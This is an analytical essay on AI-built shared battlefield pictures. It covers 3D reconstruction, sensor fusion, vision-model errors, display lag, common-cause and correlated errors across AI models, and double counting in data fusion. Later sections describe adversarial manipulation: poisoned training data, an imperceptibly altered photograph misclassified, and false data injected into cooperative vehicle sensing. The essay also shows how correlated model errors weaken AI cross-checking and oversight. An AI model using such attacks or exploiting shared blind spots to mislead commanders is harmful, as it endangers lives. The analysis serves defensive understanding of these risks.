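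Staffs have long used elevation data to calculate which ground an observer can see. The new idea is to keep the whole scene up to date from live sensors. In *Real-time digital twins with AI/ML*, Bain (2025) proposes a related system in which a software copy of every vehicle, gun and supply convoy would process incoming messages within milliseconds and alert commanders to anything unusual. Bain heads a company that sells this kind of software, and he reports no trials of the battlefield version. He also does not explain how the ground and buildings would be added to the model. The steps below therefore combine methods that exist separately, and an armed force would have to make them work together.

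### Terrain and camera positions

The scene starts with a terrain base, a grid of ground heights. Satellite surveys have mapped most of the world at a spacing of about 30 metres. Aircraft carrying lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can reduce that to a metre or less. Software lays satellite images over the grid and adds buildings. Armed forces routinely use these models for planning and training.

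The base and the information attached to it change slowly. A building can keep its position and shape while its use changes. For example, the school in Minab, Iran, was inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

To add anything from a drone's video to the three-dimensional view, the software needs the camera's position and direction. Satellite navigation gives the position, and instruments on the drone measure the direction. If the measured direction is off by one degree and the target is 3 kilometres away, the target's calculated position is wrong by about 52 metres.

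The images can help through structure from motion, a standard mapping method that finds the same corners and edges in many overlapping photographs. It then adjusts the estimated positions of the cameras and these points until the points fall where the photographs show them. This gives an accurate shape, but photographs alone cannot determine its size or its place on Earth. A model village and a real one can produce identical pictures. Someone has to tie the result to known coordinates, and an error in that step shifts the whole scene. As with gridlock between two radars, the parts of the scene then agree with each other even though they are all in the wrong place.

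### Reconstructing surfaces

Photogrammetry, the oldest method, calculates distance from the way an object shifts between two photographs. If the cameras are a distance *B* apart and point the same way, and the object shifts by *d* pixels, its distance is

*Z* = *f* × *B* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With cameras 50 metres apart and *f* = 4,000, an object 500 metres away shifts by 400 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the calculated distance by about 1.25 metres. At 1,000 metres the same error comes to about 5 metres, because it grows with the square of the distance. Repeating this for millions of points produces a surface. Photogrammetry is in everyday use in civil and military mapping. It does badly with water, glass and smooth walls, where there is little to match, and with anything that moves between photographs.

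A neural radiance field, which Ben Mildenhall and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores the scene in a neural network. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour and an opacity. To draw one pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene and blends the colours along it. If the first point along the ray has an opacity of 0.2, it contributes 20 per cent of the colour. A second point with an opacity of 0.5 contributes half of the remaining 80 per cent, and a solid wall behind them supplies the last 40 per cent. Training adjusts the network until the drawn pixels match the photographs. The original version needed one or two days to learn a scene and about half a minute to draw a picture, which was far too slow for live use.

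Gaussian splatting, which Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the network with many soft-edged ellipsoids, often millions. Each has its own position, shape, colour and opacity, and the software blends them in much the same way. Their method could draw at least 30 high-definition pictures a second after less than an hour of training. The speed of drawing a scene is easy to confuse with the speed of building it. An officer can move smoothly around a village at 30 pictures a second even when the scene was built from day-old photographs.

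Newer networks also speed up the work of estimating camera positions and distances. In 2025, Jianyuan Wang and colleagues at Oxford and Meta presented VGGT, a network that does this for a whole set of photographs in one pass. It processed 100 images in about three seconds on a powerful graphics processor. On a standard test with small objects photographed in a laboratory, its surfaces were off by about 0.4 millimetres on average. Results like this make frequent updates look feasible, but the laboratory test did not include smoke, camouflage, jamming or enemy fire.

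Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting are both trained to reproduce what the cameras saw, but different arrangements of surfaces can produce the same images. With few viewpoints, a reconstructed wall may look perfect from the drone's route but be several metres out of place when an officer views it from the street. Developers have demonstrated both methods in research and commercial products, but those demonstrations fall well short of proving them as military tools for measuring positions.

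### Fusing cameras, radar and lidar

An occupancy map divides space into small cubes and estimates whether each one is occupied, and often by what. This is useful because pictures show what a surface looks like but not always whether something solid is there. Occupancy maps come from robotics, and developers of self-driving cars have taken them furthest.

The sensors complement each other. A camera is good at telling a truck from a shed but poor at judging distance. Lidar measures distance accurately, though dust and heavy rain weaken it. Radar works in the dark and through smoke and can measure speed directly, but it gives only a coarse outline. In learned fusion, one network converts each sensor's data into features on a common grid, and another combines them. The networks learn from labelled scenes how much to rely on each sensor in different situations, and they can use patterns that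 no engineer would think to write down. But a learned network has no figure for an officer to check that is comparable to the stated variances used to set the weights in the earlier two-radar example.

Researchers score these maps by intersection over union. For vehicles, this is the number of cubes correctly marked "vehicle" divided by the number that are marked "vehicle", really contain one, or both. If a network marks 80 cubes as "vehicle", 100 cubes really contain vehicles and 60 are in both groups, the score is 60 / 120, or 50 per cent. In a common test based on city driving, methods that use only cameras typically average around 40 to 50 per cent across the types of object. The cubes are 40 centimetres wide, so even a small error in an object's predicted position lowers the score. The test usually counts only cubes that the cameras could see, so it shows little about how the network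 handles hidden space.

That driving test covers an area 80 metres square with 640,000 cubes. A brigade's area of 10 by 10 kilometres, up to a height of 100 metres, would contain about 156 billion cubes of the same size. A military system would have to use larger cubes in most places and keep the small ones for a few areas. Occupancy maps work on vehicles at short range, but extending them to a battlefield is still a proposal.

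### Moving objects and updates

Moving vehicles and people leave smears or ghosts in a reconstruction because they appear in different places in different images. One solution is to remove them from the surface model and draw them from the tracks described earlier. The software places a ready-made model of a tank or ship at the track's position, so the officer sees hatches, wheels and a gun barrel that the sensors may not have observed. The drawing can therefore be much more detailed than the evidence, which may be only four grey pixels and a label.

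When the view includes height, a track that is off by 100 metres might put a tank inside a block of flats. To avoid this absurd picture, the software could move the tank to the nearest road. That will often be correct, since tanks use roads, but it removes a sign of error that an alert officer could have noticed.

The scene must then be sent to each headquarters. In the original form of Gaussian splatting, one ellipsoid takes 59 numbers, or 236 bytes, so a million of them take 236 megabytes. Sending them over a radio link that carries one megabit per second takes about 31 minutes. Compression can shorten this considerably, and headquarters can store a base scene in advance and receive only changes. A track message is tiny and arrives almost at once. Two headquarters with different connections may therefore show the same current tracks on different versions of the ground. For example, one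 may show a tank crossing a bridge that no longer appears in the other's newer scene.

### Errors that AI adds

Vision models miss objects and report others that aren't there. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that early Maven software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, mistook trees for people. Such errors can get people killed, but fast detection can also save lives. In another case from the review, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of an imminent drone strike. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second.

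In often repeated figures from 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for soldiers, and about 30 per cent of the time in snow. Manson's 2026 book gives figures for earlier models, which succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The Pentagon has released no comparable figures for the models it now uses, so neither set is a reliable guide to them. The size of the drop is probably more informative than any single percentage, because it suggests that a test in one country is weak evidence about performance in another.

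A single percentage also leaves out false alarms. According to the same review, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. If that rate applied to an area of 100 square kilometres with 50 real vehicles, and the software found 60 per cent of them, the screen would show 30 correct boxes and 1,000 false ones. A higher detection threshold would remove many of the false boxes, but also some of the correct ones. Analysts would reject more of the false boxes, and the number remaining would depend on how much time they had.

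Overconfidence makes the sorting harder. Many classifiers turn raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the categories they know. If "tank" scores 4, "truck" 1 and "car" 0, the usual formula raises *e* (about 2.72) to each score and divides by the total, which gives "tank" 94 per cent. The formula divides 100 per cent among these three categories even when the object is a combine harvester, so if the harvester's outline happens to raise the tank score, the label can read "tank, 94 per cent". The percentage compares only the known categories. It can be read as the probability that a tank is there only if someone has tested the model on similar scenes and found that labels with this score are right 94 times in 100. Pierson, who wants much wider use of computer vision and considers it mature, concedes that there is little doctrine for handling such scores or for following errors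 through an analysis.

Broader categories help only partly. Manson reports that Microsoft initially limited its software to distinguishing people and vehicles because finer classes were too difficult. This likely reduced labeling errors, but the label "person" does not help an officer who must tell a soldier from a child.

Reconstruction can add surfaces that no sensor has observed. If a drone photographs only the south side of a house, the software can leave the north side blank or fill it with something likely. Learned methods are good at filling such gaps because they are trained on many houses. A method that is right nine times in ten can still show an unbroken wall where there is a door, or open ground where there is a trench. Older occupancy maps distinguish "unknown" from "empty". A network that must label every cube of space can lose this distinction, and a patrol choosing a route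 then can't tell unobserved ground from clear ground.

Language models produce a similar error in text. Suppose one report mentions six trucks near a river and another mentions bridging equipment at a depot 30 kilometres away. A summary might state that a bridging unit has reached the river. Neither report contains that claim, but the sentence is fluent and fits the other facts. An officer who wants to check it must read the original reports, which takes the time the summary was meant to save. Links to the sources make checking quicker, although a link can lead to a genuine report that does not support the sentence. According to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the US military is aware of this problem and does not yet have a sufficient fix.

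### A vehicle drawn 300 metres from where it is

Even if every detection is correct, the display lags behind events. Suppose a drone films an enemy truck driving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour). The video takes three seconds to reach a server, the vision model takes one second to process it, an analyst takes ten to confirm the label, and distribution adds six. The display then shows where the truck was 20 seconds ago, which is 15 × 20 = 300 metres from where it is now.

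Other objects in the same scene have different delays:

| Object moving at 15 m/s | Age of the data | Distance travelled since |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly vehicle that reports its own position | 2 seconds | 30 m |
| Enemy truck in drone video | 20 seconds | 300 m |
| Enemy truck in a satellite image | 10 minutes | 9 km |

Differences between the delays matter as much as the delays themselves. Suppose the friendly vehicle is following the truck from the drone video along a straight road, 200 metres behind it. The display draws the friendly vehicle 30 metres behind its true position and the truck 300 metres behind its own. The truck therefore appears 70 metres behind the vehicle that is following it, and a commander could reasonably conclude that the enemy is pursuing his men.

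Software can move each symbol forward to where the object should be by now, as a tracking filter does. If the truck keeps going straight at the same speed, this removes the error. If it stopped just after the drone filmed it, the corrected symbol is 300 metres too far ahead, whereas the uncorrected one would have been right. If it turned off at a right angle, the corrected symbol is about 424 metres away, which is worse than no correction. Prediction is usually worth having over 20 seconds, because most vehicles keep going for that long, but over ten minutes it is closer to a guess.

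A smooth scene makes these differences hard to see. The computer redraws everything dozens of times a second, including parts that have not been updated since last month, and the steady motion as the viewer turns makes the whole scene look like live video. The differences were easier to see in older, rougher products. In a mosaic of aerial photographs, a visible seam might separate a snowy field from a green one, and shadows pointing in different directions showed that the pictures were taken at different hours. Some reconstruction methods deliberately even out differences in light and colour so that images from many days fit together. This makes the scene easier to read, but it removes the seams and shadows that an officer could have used to tell which parts were old. Unless the designers show the age of the data in some other way, he has no reason to ask how old it is.

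## How can one error mislead every commander at once?

Suppose five commanders must each decide whether a column of vehicles is hostile. In one arrangement, each has a separate picture compiled by his own staff, and each picture is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In the other, all five use one shared picture, which is wrong only 2 per cent of the time because it combines more sensors. These invented percentages illustrate what a force gains and loses by sharing a picture.

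With separate pictures, an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 commanders get the answer wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. With the shared picture, the average falls to 0.10 commanders and the chance that at least one is wrong falls to 2 per cent. But the chance that all five are wrong rises to 2 per cent, or 1 in 50, because they all read the same answer.

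In 1,000 such decisions, separate pictures would lead to about 250 individual mistakes spread across 226 decisions, usually with only one commander wrong at a time. The shared picture would lead to 100 mistakes, but these would all fall in the same 20 decisions, with every commander wrong in each.

### Separate pictures also share sources

The figure of 3 in 10 million is far too low for real headquarters, because five staffs that compile their own pictures still rely on the same mapping agency, navigation satellites and intelligence database. If the database attributes the column's vehicles to the wrong army, all five pictures can be wrong together.

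Engineers face the same problem when they calculate the chance that a power station's main pump and its backups will all fail. They call it common-cause failure. The equivalent in a military picture is a common-cause error, a fault in something shared that makes several users or systems wrong together. Engineers usually estimate the risk with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. Lagos and Ávila (2026) explain in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* that the model divides each component's failures into those that affect only that component and those that affect the whole group. Beta (β) is the proportion that affect the whole group.

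If β is 10 per cent, a tenth of each picture's 5 per cent error rate comes from causes that affect all five pictures. The five commanders are then all wrong at once about 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent of the time. Independent errors add almost nothing to this, since five of them would have to coincide. Moving to the shared picture still raises the risk that everyone is wrong, but only fourfold, compared with about 64,000-fold under the assumption of independence.

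| Arrangement | At least one commander wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pictures, β = 0 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Separate pictures, β = 5% | 21.8% | 0.25% |
| Separate pictures, β = 10% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| Separate pictures, β = 20% | 19.3% | 1% |
| Separate pictures, β = 40% | 15.8% | 2% |
| Separate pictures, β = 50% | 14.1% | 2.5% |
| One shared picture | 2% | 2% |

Sharing makes it more likely that everyone is wrong if the shared picture's error rate is more than β times that of the separate pictures. In the table, the risk is the same either way when β is 40 per cent, and above that the shared picture is better on every measure.

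Lagos and Ávila give typical β values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where the components share their environment, design or maintenance. Five staffs in one army share all three to some extent, because they work under the same jamming and use the same software, which the same contractors update. Their β could easily exceed 10 per cent, though figures for pumps and valves are only a rough guide for headquarters.

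The model also assumes that a common cause always affects the whole group, but a faulty map might mislead only three staffs out of five. Lagos and Ávila compared several models of common-cause failure in systems of 30 components. They set each model so that when one component failed, any given other component had a one-in-five chance of failing with it. The average number of components lost in the first failure still ranged from 1.24 to 6.0 across the models. So even a commander who knew exactly how often any two headquarters are wrong together could not work out how often all of them are wrong together.

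### When sharing still wins

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how the damage from several mistakes adds up.

A shared picture is clearly safer when a single mistake is enough to cause a disaster. A friendly aircraft crossing five air defence zones needs all five commanders to identify it correctly. With separate pictures and a β of 10 per cent, the chance that at least one commander misidentifies it is 21 per cent, against 2 per cent with the shared picture. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026) applies this reasoning to a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait. It blames national air pictures that did not share tracks in real time and rejects operator error as the cause. This is a commentator's judgement, but the arithmetic supports the general point that unshared pictures give a friendly aircraft more chances to be misidentified.

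Separate pictures work better when one correct commander is enough to prevent the harm. If the column is friendly and an attack requires all five commanders to call it hostile, they would approve the attack 0.5 per cent of the time with separate pictures and 2 per cent with a shared one. But when the column is hostile, the same rule makes separate pictures worse. If the pictures mistake a hostile column for a friendly one as often as the reverse, at least one commander would block a justified attack 21 per cent of the time with separate pictures, compared with 2 per cent with a shared one.

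For most decisions, the damage lies somewhere between these cases. Suppose each mistaken commander causes one unit of damage, and there is an extra loss of *C* when all five are wrong together, because nobody is left to notice the problem or help the others. With a β of 10 per cent, the expected loss is 0.25 + 0.005*C* for separate pictures and 0.10 + 0.02*C* for the shared one. These are equal when *C* is 10, so separate pictures are better only if five simultaneous mistakes do more than three times as much damage as five mistakes made on different occasions (15 units against 5).

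In routine work, an error shared by several brigades is unlikely to do disproportionate harm. Sending fuel to the wrong place for five brigades wastes about five times as much as doing it for one. But if all five brigades turn to face an attack that is not coming and leave the real route open, they may lose the battle. A sensible policy could be to use the shared picture for most purposes and require some separate evidence for the few decisions where a joint mistake would be ruinous.

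The five staffs could also compile their pictures separately and then vote. With a β of 10 per cent, three or more would be wrong at once only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so the majority would be more reliable than the shared picture. However, this requires five full staffs and time to compare their answers, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sources they share.

### Where a shared error can enter

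An error can enter through any component that several headquarters depend on. That component determines who receives the error and what evidence could expose it.

| Shared component | Example of an error | Who receives it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source database | The file calls a building an ammunition store two years after a clinic moved in | Everyone who looks up the building | Recent observation of how people use it |
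| Sensor | A radar points half a degree off | Everyone who receives its tracks | A second sensor aligned to an outside reference |
| AI model | A vision model trained in desert labels farm machinery as rocket launchers | Every unit that runs the model, even with its own cameras | A person who looks at the image, or test results from similar terrain |
| Fusion rule | A wide gate merges two ships into one | Everyone who receives the combined track | The original reports |
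| Display | A new version hides symbols more than an hour old | Everyone with that version | The database behind the display |

A shared AI model can produce the same error in units that share no data. Five brigades may fly their own drones over different valleys and have their own analysts. But if they all run the same vision model, they will tend to mistake the same kind of machine for a launcher, and their reports will look like five separate discoveries.

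In 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) attributes the loss to a fault in that one battery's identification system, and says that today such a fault would recur wherever forces run the same AI model. This overstates the difference a little, because identical copies of ordinary software can also share a fault. Machine learning makes the fault harder to find, because engineers can read a written rule and see that it covers too many aircraft, but a trained network contains no such rule for them to read.

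Errors in identification are especially serious when software also selects weapons. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025), a CSIS report, examines "sensor and firing networks" that would cover a whole battlefield or theatre. Such a network would identify enemy targets, assign a weapon to each, and then fire, either on a human order or under rules people had approved in advance. Kuntz found no public sign that a network of this size existed, but Israel's Iron Dome does something similar against rockets over a limited area. She expects technical mistakes to be most likely during identification. If the network mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the later stages may work correctly and still fire the best available missile at the bus.

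Kuntz wants the United States to have such networks because she doubts it could otherwise stop a fast invasion of Taiwan or of eastern NATO countries. She complains that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate the algorithms will be in a new place. In her example, a model has learned to find Russian tanks from photographs of winter exercises, but the invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the crews use better camouflage. Every headquarters using that model would start to miss tanks in the same week and for the same reason.

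She also describes how small errors can add up when one algorithm depends on several others. Usually some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out, but they may all go in the same direction. In her example, experienced soldiers first search the villages where guerrillas are most active, and they label many household objects there as suspect. Software trained on their labels is then biased toward finding guerrillas everywhere. In a peaceful village it marks many harmless objects as suspect, and a program that plans the soldiers' route treats the marks as a sign of danger. More marks would not correct the mistake, because they would all come from software trained on the same labels.

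### Why more sources stop helping

A short formula shows how much shared errors limit the value of extra sources. Suppose a system averages *n* estimates of a position. Each estimate's error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances between all the pairs. There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², since each pair counts twice. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides its variance by *n*²:

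variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The term (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks as the system adds sources, but this does not reduce ρ, which represents the part of the error that all the sources share. Averaging cannot remove this shared error, just as it cannot remove a radar's bias.

The table gives the standard deviation of the average, in metres, when each source alone has a standard deviation of 100 metres.

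| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 71 | 74 | 81 | 94 |
| 5 | 45 | 53 | 66 | 90 |
| 20 | 22 | 38 | 58 | 88 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 32 | 55 | 88 |

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, five sources remove about a third of the error, leaving 66 metres, and fifteen more reduce it only to 58 metres. Even an unlimited number of such sources is worth no more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent ones. A staff with five such sources would gain about as much from adding one equally good source with unrelated errors as from adding fifteen more of the same kind.

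The formula assumes that all sources are equally good and equally correlated, which is rarely true in practice. It also deals only with accuracy. A sixth radar of the same type may add almost nothing to the accuracy of a position estimate for an aircraft that the other five can see, but it can be very useful if it covers a valley that they can't.

The larger danger is that software may assume ρ is zero when it isn't. With twenty sources and a true correlation of 0.3, it would calculate a standard deviation of 22 metres when the correct figure is 58. Each additional source would then make the picture look more certain without making it much more accurate. In the most extreme case, the sources are copies of one report, so their errors have a correlation of 1.

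### Different AI models make similar mistakes

An armed force could try to reduce the correlation by using AI models from different companies. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from language models, and it is discouraging.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. In one data set, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, they picked the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice.

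Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports a strong link between models' ability and the similarity of their errors. This makes a buyer's choice harder, because the two best models on the market will each make fewer mistakes than two mediocre ones, but their mistakes will tend to coincide.

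Two models can choose the same wrong answer simply because it is tempting. If a question has one plausible wrong option and two silly ones, two strangers would also tend to choose the plausible one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models by measuring how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other models. Some excess agreement remained, averaging 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the most different, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum.

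Tieman and Markou judged how similar models were by compressing samples of their writing, not by which company made them. A standard compression program can save more space on two texts when they have patterns in common. This measure tracked shared failures somewhat better than comparing the meaning of the answers did, although the association was modest. A command could therefore choose models by their measured differences, but even the most different pairs in the study shared some errors.

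Models from different companies can still make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the two models with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen, although the researchers had expected a checking model from a different family to share fewer errors with the model it checked. The checks that helped most paired a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with one that was quick to do so. The study covered only six arrangements, so this is just a hint about what to look for.

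Voting does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, because the models that failed chose the same wrong answer in 87 per cent of cases and so could outvote the models that were right.

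Models that interpret images are closer to those armed forces use to find vehicles. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports on 17 models, five of them from one family, that answer questions about pictures. A weighted vote among the models was right 86.7 per cent of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best single model. On 2.5 per cent of the questions, related models made the same error and outvoted the best model.

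Forecasts are a closer parallel to an intelligence estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, averaging three such models reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 8 per cent, while averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 32 per cent. A commander who asks three models what the enemy will do next learns little more than he would from one, but three matching answers are likely to make him much more confident.

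Even these correlations may understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. As with the 30-component systems, figures for pairs do not determine what happens to the whole group. The 5.2 per cent figure rests on just 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Some of the 17 may also reflect mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model appear to fail.

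Nearly all of these tests used examination questions in quiet conditions, so they do not show how often two vision models would miss the same camouflaged tank. That depends partly on the models' training images, and different developers may well have to rely on the same few image collections of foreign military equipment.

If all the models read the same faulty report, differences between them hardly matter. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that diverse models can still fail together if they all draw on one corrupted index or one set of sensor readings. If an outdated database entry lists a clinic as an ammunition store, five excellent models can all interpret the entry correctly and still misidentify the clinic.

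### How an error outlives its correction

Once someone finds an error, a shared picture is easier to correct than separate ones, because one correction can reach every screen within seconds. With five separate pictures, someone has to find and correct the error five times, or telephone the other four staffs. But officers will have used the shared picture while it was wrong, and correcting it does not correct everything they based on it.

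Suppose a vision model marks a row of irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher at 6:00 in the morning, and a hurried analyst confirms it. At 6:20 a language model includes the launcher in the morning intelligence summary. At 6:40 a targeting officer copies its coordinates into a target list. At 7:00 a brigade orders its supply trucks onto a longer road to avoid the launcher. At 7:30 another analyst gets a clearer image and deletes the launcher's symbol, which then disappears from every map.

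The summary, the target list and the order still contain the launcher. An artillery officer who works from the list has coordinates but may have no link to the deleted symbol. A truck driver takes the long road without knowing why. If a language model uses the old summary as background for the evening summary, the launcher may return as "previously reported". An officer who then finds it in both the summary and the target list may mistake the two entries for separate reports.

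Deleting the symbol also leaves officers unsure why it disappeared. An officer who saw a launcher at seven and sees nothing at eight could conclude that the symbol was a mistake, but he could just as well conclude that the launcher has driven away, and he may send a drone crew to search for it. To prevent this, the correction has to make clear that the launcher was never there, and it has to reach the people who have already acted on the error.

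Some platforms reduce the problem by linking documents to the same record. If the target list links to the launcher's entry instead of copying its coordinates, a correction to the entry can change the list too. This is a strong argument for keeping more staff work inside one system. Linking does not help with printed orders, radio messages, slides sent to an ally or what an officer remembers from a briefing.

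When a staff works faster, an error can affect more decisions before someone corrects it. If a decision takes two hours, an error corrected after one hour may never get into an order. If a decision takes three minutes, as one officer said of the drill in Morocco, a staff could make twenty decisions before the correction. Speed can also help the staff find the error sooner, because new images arrive sooner. The net effect depends on whether the force has sped up its checks as much as its decisions.

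An error can also get into the software's training data. Kuntz warns of feedback loops in systems that learn from what their users do. A search engine, for example, moves a page up its list when many people select it, so even more people select it. The hurried analyst's confirmation of the launcher might likewise become a training example that leads the next version of the model to mistake irrigation pipes for launchers. Someone would have to remove the example from the training data as well as the symbol from the map. Otherwise the error could reappear months later, in a different country, in every headquarters that installs the new version.

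### Why a shared picture attracts deception

The calculations so far assume accidental errors, which occur at random times and usually do little harm. An opponent who deliberately creates an error can choose when to attack, so an error rate averaged over a year may be a poor measure of the risk at that time.

Sharing a picture can also make it easier for an opponent to mislead every commander at once, even if each deception is less likely to succeed. Suppose that five commanders use separate pictures, and a deception has a 30 per cent chance of misleading each of them. On average it misleads 1.5 commanders, but if the chances are independent, it misleads all five only about 0.24 per cent of the time. Now suppose that they share one picture, which compares more sensors and so reduces the chance to 10 per cent. The deception then misleads only 0.5 commanders on average, but it misleads all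 five 10 per cent of the time, about 40 times as often. An opponent who wants to cause some confusion would therefore prefer separate pictures, but one who needs to mislead every headquarters at the same moment would prefer a shared picture, where he can also put all his effort into a single target.

Satellite navigation is an example of a shared source that opponents already disrupt. Merchant ships use it to find their positions, which they broadcast automatically by radio. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were exchanging strikes, interference affected hundreds of ships in and around the Persian Gulf, and tracking maps showed some of them on land. In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah after its reported position had jumped around, and analysts suspected interference there too. The ships' broadcasts could not be used to check one another because all the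 positions came from the same satellite signals. Coastal radar could still have shown where the ships were, since it does not depend on their broadcasts. An error of a few kilometres in open water is harder to notice than one that places a ship on land, because the reported position still looks normal.

Self-driving cars can exchange sensor data so that each learns about objects it cannot see, much as military units share a common picture. In 2024, Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when one participant sends false data. The deception succeeded in more than 86 per cent of their simulated cases. When the other cars compared the shared data with their own sensor readings, they detected 91.5 per cent of the deceptions, with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent. But this check requires other cars that can see the place in question, and a brigade may have only one sensor that can see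 a distant valley.

AI models give an opponent another target. Kuntz uses the term "poisoned data" for information that an opponent has manipulated to make an algorithm give wrong results, either while it is learning or when it is in use. She cites a study in which researchers altered a photograph of a university building too slightly for a person to notice, and a program identified it as a dinosaur. She expects opponents to keep trying and changing such attacks, and she thinks they will do better the more they know about the model.

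Ordinary deception can have the same effect without any tampering. A model trained on years of an enemy's exercises will predict the same habits in war, and the enemy can change them. Human analysts can be fooled in the same way, but different analysts may suspect different things. If every headquarters uses the same model, an opponent who learns what it misses can use that against all of them. If they used several models, the opponent would have to study each one, though any mistakes the models share would still help him.

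## How can one report come to look like several?

Unit A sees a parked truck and reports its position to unit B. B combines the report with its own measurement and sends the resulting track back without any record of what went into it. The track comes from another unit and agrees closely with A's own, so A treats it as new evidence and combines the two, even though half of the information in it came from A's own report.

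Engineers call this double counting. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call it "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, and *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) calls it "rumour propagation".

The table shows what happens if A and B keep exchanging tracks. Each has measured the truck's position once, with a standard deviation of 100 metres and independent errors. At every exchange, the receiver combines the two estimates with the standard fusion formula and treats them as independent.

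| Message | Receiver's stated standard deviation | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B | 71 m | 71 m |
| 2. B to A | 58 m | 75 m |
| 3. A to B | 45 m | 72 m |
| 4. B to A | 35 m | 73 m |
| 5. A to B | 28 m | 73 m |
| 6. B to A | 22 m | 73 m |

The first message brings a real gain because it combines two measurements. Nobody observes anything after that, but the stated error keeps shrinking.

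### Copies of a position and of an identity

Copies can also accumulate without a loop. Suppose a drone crew reports a truck's position with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and a brigade, a division, an ally and an intelligence database all repeat the report. A program that treats the four copies as independent calculates a variance of 10,000 / 4 = 2,500 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of 50 metres. The truck's symbol stays in the same place on the map, but its position appears more accurate than it is.

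That false accuracy makes later errors harder to correct. Suppose a new, independent report, also with a standard deviation of 100 metres, puts the truck 350 metres from the track's position. With the correct variances, the squared distance is 350² / 20,000 = 6.1, which is below the gate of 9.21, so the software matches the report to the track. With the false variance, it is 350² / 12,500 = 9.8, so the software opens a second track and shows two trucks.

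When a report concerns a contact's identity, counting copies of it as separate reports can change the identification itself. Suppose a report multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile rather than friendly by four. If the odds were even before, they are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Counting the same report three times multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives 98.5 per cent. An officer who requires 95 per cent before firing would hold fire at 80 per cent but shoot at 98.5 per cent, although nobody has observed anything new.

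NATO intelligence staffs face a version of this problem even without software. They grade the credibility of information from 1 to 6, and the top grade requires confirmation by independent sources. If they don't recognise that one report is a copy of another, they can mistake it for that confirmation.

### Keeping track of what is shared

The most direct remedy is to record the history of each estimate. If B's track carries a list of the measurements it contains, A can find its own report and leave it out. This works well in a small network, but the lists grow quickly. Fifty sensors that each report every ten seconds produce 18,000 entries an hour, and units would have to send the relevant ones with their tracks. Forsling and colleagues consider it generally cumbersome, or even impossible, to keep a record of common information.

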